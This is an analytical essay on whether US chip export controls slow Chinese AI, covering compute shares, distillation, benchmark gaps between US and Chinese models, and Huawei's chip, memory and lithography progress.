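Even a sudden jump can be hard to attribute. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). This looks like the result of better algorithms, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing capacity at the same time. If that is right, the algorithms made little difference to OpenAI's base models until it could use them at scale.

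### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Several Chinese developers have competed for years with far less computing power than their richest rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether companies with so much less compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying their richer competitors' methods, or training on the output of those competitors' models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it benefits the poorer company more than the richer one, because the richer company keeps its tenfold advantage in compute when both use the same technique.

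Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies can out-invent richer ones. Experiments need chips, and the companies with the most chips also pay the best salaries. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, reasoning models, and the laws that predict how models improve with scale.

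Copying a leading model is quicker than inventing one, but it still takes chips. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could build a leading model just by reading how it works. Distillation, or training on a competitor's output, gives the clearest advantage to a company with less compute. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, and by much more for a narrow skill such as mathematics. It concludes that the three routes together probably do not make up for a tenfold compute deficit. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for this judgment is patchy, and another breakthrough like reasoning models could overturn it.

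Some Chinese executives have sounded less confident about Chinese AI than Huang has. Liang Wenfeng complained about the chip ban, and Zhipu's Tang Jie said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening." They may be exaggerating, since an executive who wants state support or more chips has a reason to complain of a shortage. Their companies' spending on experiments is better evidence, and it supports what they say.

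### Putting the chips in one laboratory

Barath Harithas of CSIS argues that China can keep one laboratory competitive by concentrating its limited chip supply there, until frontier training runs need millions of chips. If he is right, export controls could reduce China's total computing power for years without weakening its best model.

China hardly needs to concentrate its computing power for training runs of the size Kaplan describes. A run of 10^26 operations over three months takes 32,000 H100e, about 1 percent of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk counts for all Chinese companies. A run ten times larger would take 320,000, or four data centers like Horinger, and someone would have to link them and turn away their other users. A run of 10^28 operations would take 3.2 million, more than ChinaTalk's entire count, so Harithas's strategy fails at roughly that size.

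American hardware is approaching that size. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips, and the record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, one American site could perform 10^28 operations in three months by late 2027. But 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without a single run exceeding 10^26 operations. In that case, the limit on concentration would not matter until far in the future, at least for training runs.

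Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, an average of 7 to 10 percent each. ChinaTalk puts the share of all Chinese companies combined at about 14 percent. On these figures, a Chinese national laboratory would need roughly half to 70 percent of the country's compute to match the average of these three American companies. If China's share is just over 5 percent, Epoch AI's lowest estimate, even all of the country's compute would be too little.

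Beijing could order something like this in an emergency, but it would have major drawbacks. ByteDance and Alibaba would lose the chips that serve their customers, along with the revenue that pays for new chips. More than a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's total is rented abroad, and its owners could withdraw it. The chips inside China are a mix of Nvidia and Huawei models spread across many sites, so researchers would have to adapt their software to each kind. The country would also be relying on one team's ideas, when its present strength comes partly from several companies trying different ones.

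Concentrating computing power helps China more against controls meant to limit its weapons than against controls meant to preserve a commercial lead, because a military laboratory needs much less computing power and China can already supply it.

### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Critics of the controls often say that the chip shortage itself led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. The mechanism is plausible. A company with few chips has to look for savings, and Epoch AI suggests that it may take more risks with unusual algorithms. A company with training runs many times larger loses more when an unusual algorithm fails, so it may prefer proven methods.

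DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that became more efficient under export controls, and its gains were real. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model keeps in memory as it reads and writes. Its group relative policy optimization simplifies reinforcement learning by comparing several answers to the same question, so there is no need to train a second model as a judge. Both methods would be useful even to a company with unlimited H100s, so neither is much evidence about the effect of controls.

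Another piece of DeepSeek's work fits the scarcity argument better. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes how the company's engineers set aside part of each H800's processor to manage traffic over the chip's slowed links. They would have had less reason to do this with faster links, so the export control almost certainly caused the innovation. But much of the benefit came from recovering performance that the control had taken away.

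Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI does not settle whether ordinary progress explains DeepSeek's lower use of computation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1, which assumes that o1 was built on GPT-4o, is ten times higher. DeepSeek's base model appeared seven months after GPT-4o. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, seven months of ordinary progress would explain a less than threefold difference, leaving much of the gap for scarcity or copying to explain. At MIRI's 60-fold yearly rate for followers, ordinary catching up would explain the whole gap.

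Efficiency gains at rich companies weaken the argument further. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. The comparison is uncertain because Anthropic cannot see their data, but its own training runs are small. With a quarterly bill of $10 billion, Anthropic has its own reasons to save compute.

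Better evidence would come from comparing Chinese companies with each other. ByteDance has rented large clusters in Malaysia, while smaller developers have had much less computing power. If chip shortages make developers more efficient, the companies with the fewest chips should have reduced the compute they need faster than ByteDance has, after allowing for differences in talent and distillation. The November 2026 rule may provide a cleaner test. In 2027 some companies will probably lose their rented chips while others keep theirs under license, and researchers could compare how quickly the two groups improve their methods afterward. They would have to check that BIS had not granted licenses mainly to the weaker developers.

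The algorithmic gain China needs to make up for the controls also depends on how much compute it lost. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute needs algorithms 15 months ahead to match it, and scarcity is unlikely to produce a lead that large. But the controls have not cut China's compute tenfold. If Chinese companies would have added only 25 to 40 percent more compute at home without the controls, the low estimate in the last section, an extra six to ten weeks of algorithmic progress would make up for the loss. If they would have added two and a half times as much, it would take about six months. Scarcity could plausibly produce the smaller gain. But that gain could change the race only if it stayed in China, and DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can use them on far more chips.

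## How long a lead lasts and what it is worth

American models have led Chinese ones since measurement of the gap began, but never by much. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's average lag on this index is very unlikely to have exceeded four months in 2026.

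Other measures produce quite different results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

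### Why the measurements disagree

The Stanford figure is the least informative of these. It comes from a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, about 40 points more than ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. The ratings have an arbitrary zero point, so expressing the gap as a percentage means little. On the usual chess-style scale, a 40-point lead means that people would prefer Claude's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is weak evidence of which model could finish a week-long programming task. The gap had also grown from February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was only 0.4 percent behind.

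Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. But many public tests have become too easy to separate the leaders. On one mathematics test, for example, V4 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. CAISI also used two tests with unpublished questions, and V4 did much worse on those. It scored 46 percent on abstract puzzles, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5, and 44 percent on translating software into another programming language, compared with 78 percent. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

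CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also writes the export controls, so one might suspect it of wanting to find a large lead. It did commit to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

The disagreement was sharpest in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest American models in a test of web programming. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI," according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A more skeptical analysis, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), measured K3's lag on two indexes. The British and American government testers UK AISI and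 CAISI examined its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table combines their results.

| Test | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|
| 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose | Beat GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, on 19 |
| Artificial Analysis index, mostly everyday agent and coding tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
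| Attack on a simulated company network, 32 steps | Reached step 17 on average; the best American models reached 28.5 |
| Full control of a target program, 41 attempts | Succeeded in none; the best American models averaged 20 |

K3 had nearly caught up in everyday programming but was still well behind in hacking. It also trailed a seven-month-old American model on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Moonshot's own list of tests included no hacking and little advanced mathematics.

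The gap probably narrowed during the first half of 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. That six-month lag is two months shorter than the one CAISI had measured for DeepSeek.

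Evidence from the autumn is thinner. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record-low performance gap of around 3 percent in October, but nobody can convert that figure, or Stanford's percentage, into months. DeepSeek's researchers privately estimated that month that they were three to six months behind, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Four to eight months seems a fair estimate for 2026 as a whole.

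Nearly all these figures compare public models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, the model with strong hacking abilities, from February 24, 2026. The company's first public model of similar overall ability, Fable 5, came out in June. For more than three months, Anthropic had a lead that a comparison of public models would have missed. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but American companies have lately had more reason to hold theirs back because of the harm those models could do if misused.

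### What a short lag says about the controls

China's lag behind the frontier does not settle whether the controls work. Opponents can point out that China has stayed within months of the frontier, and supporters can point out that it has never drawn level. With a sevenfold difference in compute, the formula given earlier predicts a lag of about seven months if effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and 17 months if it grows fourfold. The seven-month prediction matches the average lag Epoch AI found, although distillation and delays in learning new methods could be offsetting each other. The formula also predicts a constant lag as long as the ratio of compute is constant. The United States would therefore see a steady lag whether the controls were holding that ratio steady or were doing nothing and American companies simply had seven times as much to spend.

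Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, so it can't be used to compare the lag before and after October 2022. As a rough substitute, the earlier estimates of lost compute imply that, at the faster rate, the controls account for between one and three and a half months of the lag.

Better evidence may come soon, because American companies had become better at detecting distillation by late 2026. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The practice has not stopped. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) reported in October that new models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had benefited from it. But DeepSeek's researchers thought that completely losing access to American models could extend their lag to nine months.

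The other change is the November rule on overseas data centers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans as saying that the company normally puts out a major release every six months and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases every 12. Moving to a 12-month gap would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. China's lag would grow by less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

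Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is already late. One person familiar with it partly blamed safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could delay it into 2027. The sources are anonymous and may be exaggerating. The safeguards and the rule also came so close together that outsiders will struggle to separate the effect of losing chips from that of losing access to American models.

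### What the leader can do with a lead

The most ambitious use of a lead is to reach some decisive capability first. Whether a few months are enough depends largely on whether AI speeds up its own development. Suppose AI above a certain level makes its owner's research four times as fast, and the follower reaches that level seven months after the leader. During those seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 28. The follower then speeds up too and remains seven months behind, but the gap in capability is now four times as large as before. If research keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing.

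Even ordinary progress is fast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* cites a trend in which the length of programming tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead has AI that can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as its rival's AI can. That is commercially useful but hardly enough to dominate another country.

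The argument from acceleration also depends on the leader keeping the benefit to itself. If an American company sells access to an AI that is good at research, Chinese developers can use it for their own research or train their models on its answers. The leader's exclusive benefit then lasts only until the AI goes on sale. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, that period would have been a little over three months.

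When others soon match a capability, the value of having it first depends only on what the leader does before they catch up. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, but that did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Hacking is the clearest current example. Four American models had completed the simulated network attack before Kimi K3 did so in one of 10 attempts. Anyone can download K3-class models and run them without the developer's safeguards, so the leader's few months are useful mainly for fixing security flaws in software.

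A lead can also give the leader time to slow down and work on safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the usual measure of the lag is misleading for this purpose. They focus instead on catch-up time, which can be longer than the lag because some of China's progress depends on American progress. Besides distillation, they point to smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research as sources of this dependence. *America First* likewise says it is plausible that slowing American models would slow open-weight models elsewhere.

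*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index when it appeared, but that on the Chinese trend, no Chinese model would match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Extrapolating Moonshot's and Zhipu's own trends gives just under nine months. These trends include whatever Chinese developers were gaining from American progress, so catching up after a real American halt would probably take longer. This supports the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year more than the idea that a five-month pause would use up the lead.

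The leader still has to choose to slow down, which Rendall and colleagues doubt the United States would do. The analysis of K3 suggests American companies already give up about a month of their lead by testing models more thoroughly than Chinese companies do. A month is much shorter than the pause some supporters of the controls have in mind.

The third use of a lead barely depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, but argued that the United States would still keep its real advantage because it owns far more chips. The prediction was premature, but the argument still holds. If both countries had the same model and used the same share of their compute to run it, the United States could run seven times as many copies for research, business, intelligence or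 cyberattacks.

Efficient models reduce this advantage somewhat. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, by up to 53 percent. If Chinese models needed half as much compute for the same work, the American advantage would still be three and a half to one. Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency, since they also depend on how much profit each company wants. Still, chip controls protect this use of a lead more directly than any other.

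### Whether chip policy can act in time

A control has to affect the rival's AI before the race is decided. In 2025 David Manheim, who researches AI risk, argued that chip policy would probably fail this test whether powerful AI arrived soon or gradually. If it was near, the location of the world's chips was already settled, since new factories and power plants would hardly matter before 2028. If AI developed gradually, adding perhaps one to five percentage points to yearly economic growth by 2030, it would spread everywhere long before faster growth gave any country a decisive advantage. In that case, the countries that used AI best would benefit most, wherever the chips came from. Manheim also expected smuggling and leasing to make any ban work more like a tax.

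Erich Grunewald, who studies chip controls, replied that Manheim had combined policies that work at very different speeds. A company needs six to 12 months to buy and install AI chips, and another six to 18 to develop a model with them. Chip controls therefore start to affect new models after roughly one to two years, though they can affect the running of existing models sooner. Controls on chipmaking tools take longer, and Grunewald thought those adopted in 2025 would affect Chinese models around 2030. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip design software fall in between.

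Manheim accepted these delays and conceded that export controls on chips would probably matter. He remained doubtful about policies on where chips are made and noted that 2030 was too late for anyone who expected AI to transform the world by 2029.

Grunewald's delays, counted from the date of each rule, give the following schedule.

| Control | Starts to affect new Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Chips, October 2022 | Late 2023 to late 2024 |
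| Tools, October 2022 | Around late 2027 |
| Tools, December 2024 | Around the end of 2029 |
| A new chip control adopted in December 2026 | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
| A new tool control adopted in December 2026 | Around the end of 2031 |

The November 2026 rule may work faster than the table suggests. Grunewald's estimate starts from a missed chip purchase, but a company that loses rented chips it is already using is affected immediately. That would explain why Moonshot and Zhipu were revising their schedules within days.

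Current forecasts for powerful AI range from early in this schedule to well beyond it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, November 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates from a larger panel, which was asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

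These forecasts differ by more than the dates suggest, because beating top experts is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals. The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its evidence that research at Anthropic was accelerating. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic alone. Tadepalli's objection that more compute explains much of the acceleration applies to that estimate too.

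If the AI Futures Project is right, a new tool control would come years too late, and a new chip control would barely affect the models that matter. The United States would have to rely on its existing compute lead and on measures that remove chips from use or block their sale. Chips sold to China now could still make a difference, since buyers can within months use them to run models. If the panel is right, every control in the table acts in time, but China has more than 20 years to replace what it cannot buy. In the earlier break-even example, a control would still reduce China's compute in 2050 only if it barely sped up Chinese chip production.

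Manheim's dilemma is weakest for the years between the two forecasts. If AI becomes decisive between about 2029 and 2035, existing controls on chips and chipmaking tools will have had time to work, and China may still lack the tools to make the best chips in large numbers. Nathan Lambert's forecast of 2030 or slightly later falls in this period.

A single date is also misleading because different capabilities become important at different times. AI that can replace every office worker may be decades away, but models can already attack a simulated company network from start to finish. The number of chips available to run such models matters now to a government worried about cyberattacks.

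## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

The longer powerful AI takes to arrive, the more the success of the controls depends on how fast China replaces the chips it cannot buy. Huang and other critics say the controls will let China supply itself sooner than it would have under open trade, because they guarantee Huawei a market and make self-sufficiency a national mission. In their view, Beijing then spends more on it and pushes companies to buy Chinese chips even when foreign ones are better.

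It is hard to show that the controls sped up China's chip industry, because the industry might have grown just as fast under open trade. Chinese companies' share of their home market is also a poor guide to how much compute they produce or how far they trail the best foreign technology. If Nvidia leaves that market, they can take most of it with fairly few, fairly weak chips. By late 2026 their share had risen enormously, but their output had grown much less and the gap between their best chips and Nvidia's was widening.

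### Who sells AI chips in China

Before the controls, Nvidia had 90 percent of the Chinese market according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, or about 95 percent according to Huang, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). By the first half of 2026, its share had fallen to 34 percent. The figures below come from the research firm IDC, as reported by Zhang (2026) in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

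| Company | Share of AI chips shipped to Chinese data centers, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in those six months, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent to 678,000. Another research firm, TrendForce, expects all foreign suppliers together to have 21 percent of the Chinese AI server market in 2026, down from 34 percent in 2025 (Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Chinese chip companies would have 56 percent, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would make up the other 23 percent. The two firms define the market differently, but both describe a rapid shift toward Chinese chips.

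Shares of chips shipped are a poor measure of compute. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent share. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they would provide about 100,000 H100 equivalents of compute, less than a third of what Huawei probably delivered in the same period. If they were all H200s, Nvidia would have supplied twice as much compute as Huawei, and if they were all B200s, more than four times as much.

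Chinese developers use domestic chips mainly to run models, which is easier than training them. Blablová and Rahman studied 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to run their models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. A year later, the headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, described much the same split. That may be changing. Zhang reports that the Chinese company Sugon opened a cluster for 100,000 domestic chips in July 2026, although opening a large cluster is not the same as training a leading model on it.

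### How much compute Huawei produces

The most detailed estimate of Chinese output comes from Epoch AI, which modeled Huawei's production through 2028 and compared Huawei's published plans through 2031 with Nvidia's. It estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million in 2026.

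Each Nvidia chip also has far more computing power than a Huawei chip. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei therefore produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or about 6 percent at the high end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

To reach the figure of 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI added up the memory available to Huawei from each source:

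- 750,000 chips of a type called the 950PR use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM.
- 430,000 older 910Cs use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in.
- 240,000 chips of a type called the 950DT use Chinese-made HBM.
- 80,000 more 950DTs use smuggled HBM.

Only about one chip in six contains Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026, so some of this year's growth comes from foreign parts that Huawei cannot count on next year.

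Switching to domestic manufacturing has also made each chip weaker in some respects. Many 910Cs contain processor dies from TSMC, while Huawei relies mostly on SMIC for the 950. SMIC's production lines leave more defects, and a large die is more likely to contain one. This is probably why Huawei shrank the two dies in each chip from about 665 square millimeters to 400. In compute, a 910C counts as roughly three-quarters of an H100 and a 950 as only half. The 950PR also has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. On these figures, the number of Ascend chips nearly doubled in 2026, while their combined compute grew by only about 60 percent.

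Epoch AI then estimated that Huawei could make around 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. The table breaks Nvidia's advantage down into its causes.

| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute for each gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

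China's memory makers close most of their part of the gap in two years by expanding quickly and wasting less of what they make. But Nvidia's newer chips get much more computing out of the same amount of memory, which cancels much of China's gain. After about 2028, chip performance therefore replaces memory supply as Huawei's main problem.

These estimates cover only what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM, and it may do better. It could keep making chips with ordinary memory, though its plans through 2029 don't include this, and it could go on smuggling HBM. But even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as China made, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei also does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some of the work of running models, reaching 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. But Epoch AI assumes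 that neither SMIC nor the companies that package the chips will slow production, so the true figure could be lower.

Epoch AI also gives a rougher scenario for 2030 that is more favorable to China, in which the country's HBM capacity grows 18-fold in four years. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

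How fast that growth is depends on the starting point. From the 880,000 H100e of 2026, it means roughly doubling every year, which in the earlier break-even example never makes up for the lost imports. From the roughly 120,000 that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026, it means more than tripling every year, which would eventually make up for them. The higher rate describes how fast China is learning to do without foreign suppliers, but the lower rate is the better guide to how much compute China will have, because part of the new Chinese memory only replaces foreign memory that is running out.

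### Memory, chip factories and lithography in late 2026

Recent news about Chinese HBM makes even the lower estimates look a little optimistic. According to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that many of Nvidia's current chips use. Only 20 to 30 percent of these chips work, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to a late October Reuters report cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). CXMT still planned to begin limited production by the end of the year, because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. That would be good enough for the 950DT, but CXMT's memory will probably cost more than better foreign memory. At the end of November,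 *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume.

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last through 2030. SMIC's next process increases density by only about 20 percent, and TSMC is also improving. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips worked, compared with 90 percent of TSMC's.

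Huawei nonetheless promises to double the performance of its chips in 2027 and again in 2028. Most of the improvement would have to come from putting more silicon into each package, which makes every defect more expensive. Even if Huawei succeeds, its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 will appear in late 2028, four years after the B200. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

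Nvidia's lead over Huawei in raw performance is growing. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman found only a threefold gap, down from tenfold in 2018. Some of the apparent reversal comes from a difference in tests, since Blablová and Rahman compared 16-bit calculations and Epoch AI compares 4-bit ones, at which Nvidia's latest chips excel. The gap is also smaller per dollar. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

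In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes to fit as many transistors per square millimeter of chip as a far more advanced factory could print in one layer. It is starting with phone chips because they are small. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of phone-sized dies work, only about 12 percent of dies as large as the biggest AI chips will. A two-layer stack needs two good dies, so about half of the small stacks would work but only about 1 percent of the large ones. Huawei plans to first use the technique in an Ascend AI chip in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

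Without EUV, SMIC has to make its best chips on ASML's DUV machines. In July The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making a domestic alternative. The planned output is low for "mass production". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) puts the target at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 comparable machines in a typical year. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a higher target from the *Financial Times*, though that target may refer to a different production effort. The *Financial Times* had earlier compared the design to a machine ASML introduced in 2008. Some prototypes contain lenses from the German company Zeiss, possibly bought secondhand, and many other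 parts come from Japan. SMIC is testing the machines on simpler chips and still depends on ASML for production.

China is much further from a working EUV machine. A team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 that produced EUV light but no working chips, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Tom's Hardware reports that a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt light source that is three to five years from mass production, according to Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026).

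ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips. China should be quicker because it knows that the method works and can take apart ASML's older machines. But the experts quoted in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that it will have a viable machine within ten years. One of them, the materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, thinks China may be publicizing its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, publicly confirmed in October that China was developing EUV, though this is stronger evidence that China is trying than that it is succeeding.

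### What changed after 2022

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the October 2022 rule, so the 2022 controls cannot have started its push for one. It set up the chip fund in 2014, issued the industrial plan in 2015, and identified hardware as a national weakness in its 2017 AI plan. In 2019 it began offering Chinese chip experts abroad signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000), and the EUV project grew out of that recruitment campaign.

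However, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to withhold EUV machines in 2018 and put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, so some of China's effort before 2022 may have been a response to these earlier measures. Reuters' sources believed that export restrictions had slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency for years, although restrictions can easily give China more reason to try while making it harder to succeed.

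Government funding continued to grow after 2022. The Cipher Brief cites a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate of well over $150 billion in state support between 2014 and 2030. In 2024, Beijing set up a third national chip fund with $47.5 billion, about as much as the first two combined. Chinese investment in chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, even as total chip investment dipped. But the third fund might have been just as big without the controls, since the first two were also large for their time.

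The purchasing rules are easier to connect to the controls. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity in China have had to buy at least half of the equipment for it from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) reports that Chinese companies also need Beijing's approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. In the eight years between the first chip fund and the 2022 rule, Beijing let its companies buy nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia. It wanted self-sufficiency throughout, but began to enforce that goal on AI companies only after the United States had shown that it could cut them off.

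Chinese factories have also become much more willing to buy Chinese tools. According to figures from China's semiconductor industry association cited by Tom's Hardware, the domestic share of their equipment purchases was 35 percent in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. The share was above 40 percent for etching and thin-film deposition, 25 percent for measurement tools, and 18 percent for lithography, where it was mostly for older kinds of chips and for packaging. Factory managers have little reason to risk production on an untried Chinese machine when they can buy from Applied Materials, but they have a very good reason if they may lose access to spare parts next year. Each Chinese machine in regular use also helps its maker improve the next.

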